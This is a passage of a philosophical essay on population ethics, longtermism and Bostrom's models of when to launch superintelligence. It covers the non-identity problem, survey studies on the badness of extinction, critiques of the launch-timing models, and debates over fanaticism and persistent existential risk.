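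Simple person-affecting views also face what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Who is born depends on which sperm fertilizes which egg. A major policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after two centuries almost nobody alive would have existed under a different policy. Suppose a government uses up its country's resources, and the people who live there 200 years later have hard lives that are still worth living. If the government had conserved the resources, different people would have lived there and had better lives. Using up the resources wasn't worse for the people who do live there, who would otherwise never have existed, so on a simple person-affecting view it did no harm to the future.

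Bostrom relied on the same fact in a footnote. He inferred that, on such a view, our choices typically make no future person better or worse off, except those already conceived. His version of the argument for people who hold this view therefore focuses on people alive now.

Someone who holds such a view can accept this result and say that the government wronged no one. A more attractive reply is to compare whoever would live under each policy and hold that they should live as well as possible, whoever they are. This explains why using up the resources is wrong when the same number of people would live either way, but it doesn't imply that more people would be better. The non-identity problem therefore refutes the simplest person-affecting views without establishing Bostrom's premise.

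### From a loss to a duty

Someone can agree that an empty universe would be a terrible loss and still deny that people must give up a great deal to prevent it. Utilitarians can't easily hold this view, because they think people ought to do whatever has the best results. Most other moral views leave people some freedom to put their own lives and commitments first.

This freedom matters because the total view can justify very large sacrifices. On Tarsney and Thomas's assumptions, and with a future confined to Earth, reducing risk by one in 20 million would justify lowering everyone alive today to a life barely worth living. With 10³⁵ future lives, a far smaller reduction would be enough. Philosophers have long objected that utilitarianism demands too much, and this is an extreme case.

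Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher who worked with Caviola and colleagues on their surveys, argued in 2021 that the far future changes the objection that utilitarianism demands too much. Philosophers had assumed that utilitarianism requires the well-off to give most of their money to the very poor. Once the far future counts, it seems to require them to put future generations ahead of both themselves and the poor. A right to keep some of one's own money doesn't answer this, because the donor was already willing to give up the money that would have helped the poor. To justify giving it to the poor, one has to say that existing people have stronger claims to help than people who might never exist.

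Denying a duty to make great sacrifices doesn't restore the case for speed. A donor who thinks she owes the future only 1 per cent of her income can still ask whether that money would do more good if spent on safety or on faster progress. The limit on sacrifice matters more if going slower greatly harms people alive now, for instance by delaying a cure for a disease they have.

### Evidence on ordinary judgment

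Parfit expected most people to see a larger difference between peace and a war with survivors than between that war and extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, in an experiment with 1,251 British participants. One of the five groups, with 257 people, ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. The researchers chose 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference between the first and second or between the second and third was greater. The researchers counted extinction as "uniquely bad" for those who chose the second difference.

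The other four groups read altered versions, and the researchers repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans.

| Version | British participants who found extinction uniquely bad | American participants who did |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
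| Survivors' descendants have a long and extremely good future | 77% | 67% |

All the increases were statistically significant except the one for sterility among Americans. In a sample of 196 Oxford students, the share who found extinction uniquely bad rose from 37 per cent in the original version to 77 per cent in the version with the very good future. Among people who considered existential risk the most important cause, 24 of the 28 who answered the follow-up question in the original version found extinction uniquely bad.

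Parfit was right about most people's first answer. Schubert and colleagues think that participants focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long term, which fits the effect of a simple reminder. It is harder to tell whether those who changed their minds saw the absence of future happy lives as a loss. In the version with the very good future, participants also read that extinction would mean the loss of all human knowledge and culture. That could have moved some of them, like the people Parfit described who would mourn lost science and art more than a lost sum of happiness.

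Caviola and colleagues asked about happy lives directly, as part of nine experiments with 5,776 participants in total. In one, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad, and rated the effect of adding one person on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning no change. The average rating was 5.06 for an extremely happy person and 3.08 for an extremely unhappy one, so participants on average rejected neutrality and showed no sign of the asymmetry. In another experiment, with 369 Americans, adding a happy person scored 5.64 when the world was empty and 4.74 when it already held ten billion people, which roughly fits a variable-value view.

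Participants stopped preferring larger populations at sizes well below Bostrom's numbers. When 402 Americans compared two happy civilizations, one ten times the size of the other, they preferred 10,000 people to 1,000 but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. The median ideal size was 1.5 million. This isn't good evidence that they would accept a nearly empty universe, because some participants worried about crowding even though the instructions ruled it out, and the instructions didn't rule out that other people might exist elsewhere.

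Participants also cared about averages. When two populations had the same total happiness, a group of 427 Americans preferred, on average, the smaller one, in which each person was happier. Another 398 compared unhappy populations with the same total suffering and preferred, on average, the larger one, in which each person suffered less. Only 47 per cent of participants across the two groups recognized that the totals were equal. In a study with 461 participants, those told to think hard shifted towards preferring the population with the better total.

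The Unjournal, which evaluates published research, commissioned two reviews of the work. Reinstein, who summarized them, called the work a strong start that needs follow-up. One reviewer, Stijn Bruers, had only weak confidence that people reject neutrality and the asymmetry, because they might answer differently if given other options. The other reviewer, who was anonymous, objected that the questions forced participants into a utilitarian framework and that an average of conflicting moral views may be a view that nobody holds.

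A survey can't establish whether an uncreated happy life is a loss. But philosophers often defend neutrality as intuitive, and these results weaken that defence. They don't give comparable support to total utilitarianism, because participants also cared about average happiness and didn't want ever larger populations.

People also seem to distinguish between how bad extinction would be and how much society should do to prevent it. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 66 to 70 per cent of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction within about a century would be bad. Yet when 251 Americans ranked eight social issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In an earlier sample of 185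 Americans, the median estimate of the risk this century was 5 per cent, but the median participant said the risk would have to be 30 per cent for reducing it to be society's highest priority.

Coleman and colleagues tested whether learning about expected value would lead people to give more priority to preventing extinction, as a total utilitarian might expect. Some of the 568 Americans in the study took a 10-to-15-minute course, which used the example of a volcano whose eruption was unlikely but deadly enough to be worth preparing for. The course made no difference to the priority they gave to preventing extinction. The researchers suggested that participants may have ranked present problems so high partly because they favoured people already alive, but the study hadn't examined this closely.

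## What follows if only existing people count

A person-affecting view removes the total utilitarian's main reason for putting safety first. But extinction would still kill everyone alive, and people alive today could benefit from the settlement of space if they lived long enough. In the last part of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argues that what a utilitarian with this view should do depends on whether anyone now alive has a real chance of living to see space settled.

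### The two cases of 2003

If nobody alive today will live long enough to benefit from space colonization, delaying it wastes nothing. Bostrom counted only what extinction would take from the living, an average of about 40 more years from each of six billion people. He put this loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. One percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 60 million expected deaths, about as many as occur each year from all causes. On these assumptions, reducing existential risk is a very important cause but not a dominant one, and people should work out where their help would do the most good.

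Gregory Lewis estimated on the EA Forum in 2018 that reducing existential risk costs roughly 10,000 dollars per year of life saved, counting only people who already exist. The best global health charities save a year of life for less, but the figure compares well with what rich countries pay for additional healthcare.

In the second case, some people alive now might see space settled, because researchers might learn to halt and reverse ageing in time. Bostrom argued only that forecasts of technology have too poor a record for anyone to justify putting the chance below, say, 1 per cent. Those who survived that long might live for billions of subjective years with greatly expanded minds. A 1 per cent chance of a billion years is an expected ten million years, compared with the 40 that people could otherwise hope for.

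How much better that is depends on how quickly extra life loses value. Bostrom accepted that extra money loses value quickly, since Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means, but he saw no clear reason why healthy years and mental powers must too. If value rises with lifespan to the power of 0.74, a figure he later took from health economics, the 1 per cent chance is worth about 3,000 times as much as an ordinary 40 years. If value rises only with the logarithm of lifespan, the same chance is worth about as much as living 47 years instead of 40.

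If extra years of life keep enough of their value, extinction is much worse for the living than losing 40 years each, because it also destroys their chance of an enormous gain. But they also lose that chance if they die of old age before the technology arrives. So on this view speed competes with safety, and people have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of dying during a delay.

### Launching now or never

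Bostrom quantified that balance in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The benefit in the paper's models is a long and healthy life, which superintelligence might provide by finding cures for disease and ageing. He left out space settlement and also what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens, infinite value and digital minds with moral status.

The simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Where *x* is the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

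(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so at any risk below about 97 per cent.

The general version uses the yearly risk of death before a launch, *m₀*, and after a successful one, *m₁*, together with the quality of a year of life before and after, *q₀* and *q₁*. Launching then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

*x* < 1 − (*q₀* × *m₁*) / (*q₁* × *m₀*).

If a successful launch raised life expectancy by only 20 years, to 60, the limit would be 33 per cent. It would rise to 67 per cent if all 60 years were also twice as good as present ones, and to 93 per cent if they were ten times as good.

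Never launching is a weak alternative, because everyone now alive would die within about a lifetime. Almost any gamble looks good by comparison, including some that are much worse than launching later. At a 90 per cent risk, an immediate launch gives the average person an expected 140 years of life. If safety work cut that risk by a tenth each year, launching after 15 years would give nearly 800 years.

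### How long the living should wait

In the next model, Bostrom lets people choose the date. The transition risk starts at *p₀* and falls at the rate *r* as safety work advances, while people go on dying at the rate *m₀*. If the launch comes after *t* years, the average person alive today can expect to live another

(1 − *e*^(−*m₀t*)) / *m₀* + *e*^(−*m₀t*) × (1 − *p₀e*^(−*rt*)) / *m₁*

years. The first part counts the years before the launch. The second is the chance of living until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero shows that people should wait only while the risk is above

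(*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*).

Suppose, for illustration, that safety work cuts the risk by 5 per cent a year, which makes *r* about 0.0513. With *m₀* at 1/40 and *m₁* at 1/1,400, the threshold is 0.0243 / 0.0763, or about 32 per cent. If the risk is below that threshold, launching immediately gives existing people the longest expected lives. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, they should wait just under nine years, until it falls to 32 per cent, which gives them an expected average of 774 more years of life.

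Bostrom gives no results for 5 per cent, but the formula comes from the paper's first appendix and reproduces the waits he gives for other rates.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 17 years |
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 31 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
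| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper has 14.3 years where the table has 31. A commenter who rebuilt the model spotted the misprint, and the formula confirms the correction.)

Binder's impersonal model has a threshold of the same form, but uses the background risk to humanity instead of individual mortality. That risk is much lower than individual mortality, so his threshold is much lower too. If safety improves by 5 per cent a year and the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the threshold is about 2 per cent, compared with 32 per cent using individual mortality.

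If the risk starts at 10 per cent, someone who cares only about humanity's survival should wait 33 years, while someone who cares only about people alive today should launch now. After 33 years, about 56 per cent of the people alive today would be dead. The average remaining life expectancy of everyone alive today would be about 620 years with the wait, compared with 1,260 if the launch went ahead immediately.

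A total utilitarian should accept a delay of at least ten million years to reduce the risk by one percentage point. A year's delay reduces existing people's chance of benefiting by about a fortieth, so when the risk is already low, they should accept only about five months for the same reduction. A pause that makes a launch substantially safer can still be justified.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

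In the basic model, a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year, and a successful launch makes life longer but no better. Bostrom changed these assumptions one at a time. Each row of the table below includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 9.4 years | no wait |
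| Discount rate of 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years |
| Life twice as good after the launch | no wait | 6.7 years | no wait |
| Extra life loses value as lifespan grows | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting makes people more patient in the second row because it shrinks the value of the centuries they might gain more than the value of the years they might soon lose. In the choice between now and never, a 3 per cent discount rate has the same effect as adding 3 percentage points to both annual death rates, and it lowers the highest risk worth taking from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. The paper's most striking number, 97 per cent, therefore depends on giving full weight to years centuries away.

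A higher discount rate lengthens the best wait before launch if success would only extend life, but shortens it if life would also be much better, because waiting postpones the improvement. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years when only the length of life changes. When life would also be twice as good, the wait shortens from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

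There is a limit to how much haste a better future can justify. With a discount rate *ρ*, the threshold for an immediate launch can never exceed

(*m₀* + *ρ*) / (*m₀* + *ρ* + *r*),

however good or long life becomes. At a 3 per cent discount rate, and with the risk falling by a tenth a year, this is 34 per cent. A marvellous prize is also a reason not to ruin one's chance of getting it.

The same limit answers a complaint about the figure of 1,400 years. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where the paper also appeared, called the number arbitrary and said a million or a billion years would have favoured an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that the choice was somewhat arbitrary, but replied that his fuller models wouldn't give that result even with a billion years. The simple timing model doesn't either. In the illustrative case, making life after the launch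 endless raises the threshold only from 31.8 to 32.8 per cent.

For the last row of the table, Bostrom assumed that value rises with discounted, quality-adjusted lifespan to the power of 0.74. This is only mildly cautious, since a person with these preferences would risk her whole remaining life if she had at least a 60 per cent chance of doubling it. Bostrom thinks few people would accept such a bet on a coin flip, and many would presumably want much better odds than 60 per cent.

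Even with this caution, people in the model launch while the risk is still high. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, they launch when there is about a 21 per cent chance that everyone dies. If the risk halves each year, they wait until that chance is about 4 per cent.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The models so far assume that people could launch superintelligence today and that safety improves steadily. Bostrom then divides the wait into the time before the capability exists and a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the capability arrives, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow again once they have solved the easier problems.

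In one of his eight scenarios, the capability is five years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years, then 25 per cent for a year, 5 per cent for five years and 2 per cent after that. The risk therefore falls by almost half in the first 16 months with the system, compared with less than a quarter in the five years before it.

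If launching today would carry a 50 per cent risk, the best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years. It is about nine months for a 20 per cent risk and five years for a 95 per cent risk. These results use the 3 per cent discount rate and the other assumptions in the last row of the table.

Bostrom also considers what happens if people can reach the capability sooner. In the same scenario, with a starting risk of 50 per cent, they do best to skip the five years, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. He summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should move quickly towards the capability, then be ready to slow down before putting it to full use.

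Only the second half of this advice carries over easily to a total utilitarian. At the scenario's rates, launching after 1.3 years carries a 26 per cent risk, while using the five years and then pausing would reduce it to 20 per cent. Existing people accept the extra six percentage points of risk to gain five years. A total utilitarian would accept that extra risk only if those five years carried a comparable background risk. If the starting risk is 80 per cent, even existing people should use the full five years and then pause for another 2.2.

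The best pause also depends on how dangerous life is while people wait. AI just short of superintelligence might spread bioweapons or provoke a major war. If the death rate doubled when the capability arrived, the 2.2-year pause would shrink to 1.3 years. If a medical breakthrough instead cut the death rate at that point to the level expected after a successful launch, the best pause at a starting risk of 50 per cent would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years. At 80 per cent it would grow to 7.4 years, or 22 years with a discount rate of 1.5 per cent.

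People could also test the system during the pause. In Bostrom's model of such testing, they consider it equally likely that the risk when the capability arrives is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. They run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment. A system with a 95 per cent risk will therefore nearly always fail. One with a 20 per cent risk will pass four times out of five, so a few passes can't reliably distinguish it from one with a 10 per cent risk.

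The best plan is then a rule for deciding when to launch based on the test results, instead of a fixed date. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. In another scenario, it shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk. Testing increases expected value in both, because people can launch sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones. This works only if the people in charge are willing to delay a launch after a failed test.

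### Who gains most from haste

People have 40 years left on average, but the acceptable risk varies widely with how long a person has left. In the illustrative case, where safety improves by 5 per cent a year, someone with ten years left gains life expectancy from an immediate launch at any risk below 66 per cent, while someone with sixty years left should want the risk below 23 per cent. Bostrom points out that people who are poor or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain.

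He therefore thinks that giving priority to the worse off usually favours an earlier launch. He argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

The old have fewer years left but have already lived more, so whether they count as worse off depends on which we measure. Bostrom rejects the idea that having lived longer weakens a person's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50. If there is only one dose, he finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely for having lived less so far.

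A more serious challenge is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. On this view a successful launch offers less, and the young stand to lose the most from a failed one, so the best launch date is significantly later. Bostrom replies that long lives seem unappealing now because old age brings illness and loneliness, which a successful launch could remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their time, but it doesn't show how much anyone would value another century of life after the first eight.

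### Delay in practice

These calculations assume that a single decision-maker can set the launch date. Bostrom warns that real attempts to slow AI might go wrong. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. A ban might move the work to military projects or less cooperative states, and enforcing it worldwide might require a dangerous concentration of power. Computer hardware could keep improving while a ban was in force, so that AI would advance explosively once the ban ended.

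A temporary halt might also become permanent, since there may always be someone in charge who would prefer to wait a little longer. The model itself doesn't create this problem. If people reran it each year, the recommended wait would get shorter, because the risk would have fallen while the threshold stayed the same. One commenter mistakenly thought the result would be three more years every time.

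Bostrom finds a pause more attractive if the leading developer uses some of its lead for extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority to enforce it, and it ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that any such lead is currently only a few months, which is shorter than many of the pauses that are optimal in his models. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

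### Caring about more than one's own lifespan

The most damaging objection is that existing people care about more than how long and how well they live. Jan Kulveit, commenting on the paper, pointed out that many want their children to be happy, or want the world not to end. Haggstrom makes a similar criticism in *Full speed ahead!*. He expects that most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of being killed by AI they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, and that they wouldn't agree to even 1 per cent.

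Bostrom replied that the paper does consider concern for others. An old woman might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but young people might want an earlier one for their parents' sake, so these effects may roughly cancel. He thought that wanting the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk. His point about relatives is reasonable, but it covers only concern for people already alive. Someone who holds a person-affecting view can still accept that humanity's survival matters *to* existing people, and that extinction would thwart what they want.

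Even a modest concern for future generations makes the best wait much longer. The commenter who found the misprint supposed that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for those generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth a year, the best wait then rises from eight months to 11 years. Living people's life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to about 1,008, and by the model's formula the risk at launch falls from about 19 per cent to 6. Every wait in the basic model grows by at least four years. If people would give up half their life expectancy, the launch comes at least 28 years later in every case.

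People disagree about how much existing people care about future generations. One commenter who defended the paper cited falling birth rates and weak action on climate change as signs that people care mainly about those already alive. A critic replied that nearly any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all went on to live happy lives. Both can be right, since people can care much less about distant generations than about their families and still be unwilling to risk everything for a longer life.

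### Consent and the uses of an average

Haggstrom also objects that the paper doesn't mention consent. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree to superintelligence first, though he doesn't insist on unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Kulveit similarly objected that the comparison with surgery leaves the decision to a planner instead of the patient. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that analysing the risks can help her make it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it leaves open who may decide. The comparison is weakest here, because nobody could opt out of a launch the way a patient can refuse an operation.

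The models also average over people, so they don't show who gains and who loses. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the share of humanity that dies. A commenter observed that, under the now-or-never model, it would then be acceptable to kill 97 per cent of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model shows only which risks would raise life expectancy, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. He added that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that many people care about inequality in outcomes as well as in chances.

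The average also depends on everyone getting the new medicine. Another commenter asked what would happen if only about 3,000 billionaires got it. Spread over eight billion people, their gain would raise average life expectancy by less than five hours. If a tenth of humanity benefited, a launch would still raise the average at any risk below 77 per cent, but nine people in ten would face that risk and gain nothing.

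Other critics objected that the models treat failure as a quick death. A badly controlled superintelligence, or one that served a few powerful people, might instead leave others in lasting misery, which would be worse. If that is a real possibility, the tolerable risk is lower.

Existing people might also find another way to live longer. Commenters suggested ordinary biotechnology, or preserving the dead until medicine could revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify a longer wait, though he noted that very few people have chosen preservation. His results for falling death rates allow for such progress, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is. If it is likely, the waits in his main tables are too short.

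### Whether the stance is meant as advice

Some readers thought the paper should not have adopted this point of view. One compared it to advising someone willing to kill others to avoid dying, and argued that under it, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. The now-or-never formula does imply that people with 40 years left should accept any gamble that offers better than a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years.

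Bostrom replied that he isn't arguing that this stance is correct and wouldn't endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may deserve some weight alongside other stances, like a group of members in a parliament, and that working out what each one implies is useful. He also argued that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. He noted that his earlier papers had worked from an impersonal view that is even further from political practice.

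Haggstrom calls the paper's disclaimer a "deniability clause". He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave the impersonal one for later, and he fears that policymakers will treat the published one as a case for rushing ahead. Kulveit also expected people to quote it that way. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible and said he had no particular talent for staying "on message".

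The critics have a point about the wording. The conclusion describes surgery for an otherwise fatal condition as the right analogy for developing superintelligence. The analogy fits individual people, who will all die without some new treatment, but humanity can outlive all its present members. Bostrom told one commenter that if people could be made safe both individually and collectively, even the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious pace.

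## Whether a small chance of a vast future should decide what we do

A total utilitarian has to compare safety with every other good cause as well as with speed, and the size of the future can make that comparison extremely lopsided. In 2013 Bostrom gave an example using his smallest estimate, the 10¹⁶ lives that Earth could support by itself. Suppose an act lowers existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or one chance in a hundred million. Multiplying the two numbers gives 100 million lives, so an act that will almost certainly make no difference is worth as much as saving 100 million people for certain. With his figures for simulated minds, a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point was enough to outweigh a billion lives.

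This result depends on premise 7, that one ought to choose the act with the highest expected value. Some critics reject that premise. Others accept it but think Bostrom multiplied the wrong numbers, because humanity may not last long even if it survives this century, or because nobody can tell which acts would help.

### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom himself wrote one of the best-known warnings about this kind of reasoning. In a short dialogue from 2009, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet. He promises to come back the next day and use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that he will. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, which Pascal values more than the money, so he hands over his wallet. Being more sceptical wouldn't have protected him, because the mugger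 could have promised more.

Work on existential risk is different because the danger is plausible. Nuclear weapons exist, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on catastrophic risks gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for human extinction by 2100. The chance that any one donor or researcher will make the difference is tiny. But if ten million people each reduce the risk by one in a billion, together they reduce it by one percentage point, and few people would call that a foolish gamble. A rule of ignoring such small individual contributions would be bad for the group.

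Ignoring small probabilities protects Pascal from the mugger, but the philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that it doesn't refute longtermism, according to a forum *Summary* of her paper. The point about groups supports her only in part, because having more people contribute doesn't make a surviving humanity any more likely to fill other galaxies with simulated minds. A person who thinks that very unlikely still has to decide how much weight to give that possibility.

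### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

It is hard to refuse the mugger on principle without also refusing gambles that seem clearly good. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years but has only a 99.9 per cent chance of working. He then offers a hundred years, again reducing the probability by a thousandth of its value, and so on. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

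Each swap seems like an improvement, but the whole series seems disastrous. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking gambles must have at least one of these features:

- **Recklessness:** for any sure benefit, however great, there is some larger prize that would be better even at an arbitrarily tiny probability.
- **Timidity:** sometimes no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a tiny fall in its probability.
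- **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof has the same structure as the story. If a theory isn't timid, a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for a slight fall in probability. We can therefore start with a sure benefit and move to gambles with smaller and smaller probabilities, each better than the one before, until the probability is as small as we like. If betterness is transitive, the last gamble is better than the sure benefit, so the theory is reckless.

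Many philosophers call recklessness "fanaticism". Anyone who maximizes expected value is reckless unless value has an upper limit, and total utilitarians recognize no such limit. Bostrom's total utilitarian can refuse a particular mugger if she thinks the chance that he will keep a promise shrinks faster than the promise grows, but she can't refuse every gamble of this kind.

### What timidity costs

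The simplest way to avoid recklessness is to suppose that value levels off, so that no number of future lives could be worth more than a trillion lives are worth now. The cut in risk in Bostrom's example would then be worth at most 10,000 lives instead of 100 million, and adding simulated minds in other galaxies would change nothing. This limit removes the most extreme conclusions, but cutting existential risk by a whole percentage point could still be worth ten billion lives, which can leave it among the most important causes.

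A limit to how good things can get also makes the value of an act here depend on what has happened elsewhere. If enough good things happened long ago in distant galaxies, the universe might already be close to the limit. Greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would then be worth almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find this implausible. They think a limit to how bad things can get is even harder to believe in, because extra years of misery don't seem to matter less as they add up.

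They also give an argument against timidity that doesn't depend on limits to value. Suppose a raffle has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. We change it so that a win saves 10,000 lives, except that one win in a hundred saves only 999. This seems much better. A second change means that a win usually saves 100,000 lives, but the unlucky one in a hundred saves 998. After a thousand such changes, a win usually saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, but the unlucky one in a hundred saves nobody, so the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10 to 9.9 per cent. A timid person might have to prefer the original raffle, even though every change seemed like an obvious improvement.

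One alternative, which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714, is to ignore small probabilities. Its main difficulty is that the probability of an outcome depends on how finely we describe it. A 50 per cent chance of ten happy years can also be described as a very large number of tiny chances, one for each way those years might go. If we ignore each of them, the 50 per cent chance seems worthless. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this by ignoring the best and worst outcomes up to some small total probability, except to break ties. This version still leads to an extreme form of timidity.

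Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism with what Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, calls the Indology argument. Suppose someone rejects fanaticism and is very unsure how much good the world contains, partly because she doesn't know how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley. If she is uncertain enough, a long shot at a vast gain can give her a better chance of reaching any given total of good than the safe option does. It then seems irrational to refuse the long shot. But she may know that she would choose the safe option if historians told her exactly how well those people lived, whatever they said. By taking the long shot, she would be acting on a judgement that she knows she would give up if she learned more.

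This is a real problem for those who reject fanaticism, but the fanatic has a similar one. Suppose we toss a coin until it lands heads, and save two lives if that takes one toss, four if it takes two, eight if it takes three, and so on. Each possible result adds one life to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite, and the fanatic prefers the game to any finite number of lives. But every result is finite, so she knows that whatever she wins, she will want to exchange it for another game once she learns the result.

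Being unsure which theory is right doesn't help much. Beckstead and Thomas argue that someone who handles moral uncertainty by maximizing expected value must be reckless if she gives recklessness any credence, for the same reason that a small credence in a zero discount rate can outweigh a large credence in a higher one. No known theory avoids all these problems. Bostrom's premise is therefore no worse off than its rivals, but the case for safety is much stronger when it doesn't depend on the smallest probabilities.

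### Infinite value

In 2003, Bostrom set aside the possibility that human actions have consequences for infinitely many people. A total utilitarian who maximizes expected value has to exclude it. If she thinks there is even one chance in a trillion trillion that a surviving humanity would create infinitely many happy lives, the expected value of survival is infinite. Ten per cent of that value and 1 per cent of it are both infinite too, so she can no longer say that reducing the risk by ten percentage points is better than reducing it by one.

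She could instead compare acts by how likely they are to produce infinite value. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite payoff above every finite payoff. The number of lives that the galaxies could support would then matter only when two acts were equally likely to produce infinite value. Survival might still come first, since an extinct humanity can't produce anything, but religious devotion might come first instead. Pascal argued in his wager that a chance of infinite happiness in heaven outweighs any finite sacrifice on Earth.

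One reason to leave infinite value out is that humanity can reach only a finite amount of space. This makes infinite value unlikely, but under a reckless theory, any chance above zero still matters. Another is that philosophers haven't agreed on how to make decisions when infinite value is possible, so conclusions that depend on it are very insecure. This is a sensible reason to set infinite value aside for now, but someone who does so is ignoring some possibilities with enormous stakes. She then needs to explain why she won't also ignore a one-in-10²⁰ chance of saving a vast but finite future.

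### If the danger never ends

Even someone who is happy to maximize expected value may find that reducing existential risk is worth much less than Bostrom thought. David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, considers what happens if the danger continues after this century. His starting point is a simple model by Ord. Each century of human life has the same value *v*, and in each century there is the same risk *r* of extinction. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*i*, so the expected value of the future is

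*v* × [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*) / *r*.

The future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20 per cent per century, but 999 if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − *r* to 1 − (1 − *f*)*r*, an increase of *fr*. If humanity survives, this century and the ones that follow have an expected value of *v*/*r*. The cut is therefore worth

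*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

Halving a 20 per cent risk is worth as much as halving a 2 per cent risk, because the level of risk cancels out. When the risk is high, a given proportional cut adds more to the chance of surviving this century, but the future that follows is likely to be shorter. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one extra century. But a cut of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth a hundred times as much when the risk is 0.2 per cent as when it is 20 per cent.

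People often argue for work on existential risk by emphasizing how high the risk is. Ord, for example, estimates a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century. On this model, however, a higher risk doesn't make the work any more valuable if the risk will continue at the same rate in later centuries.

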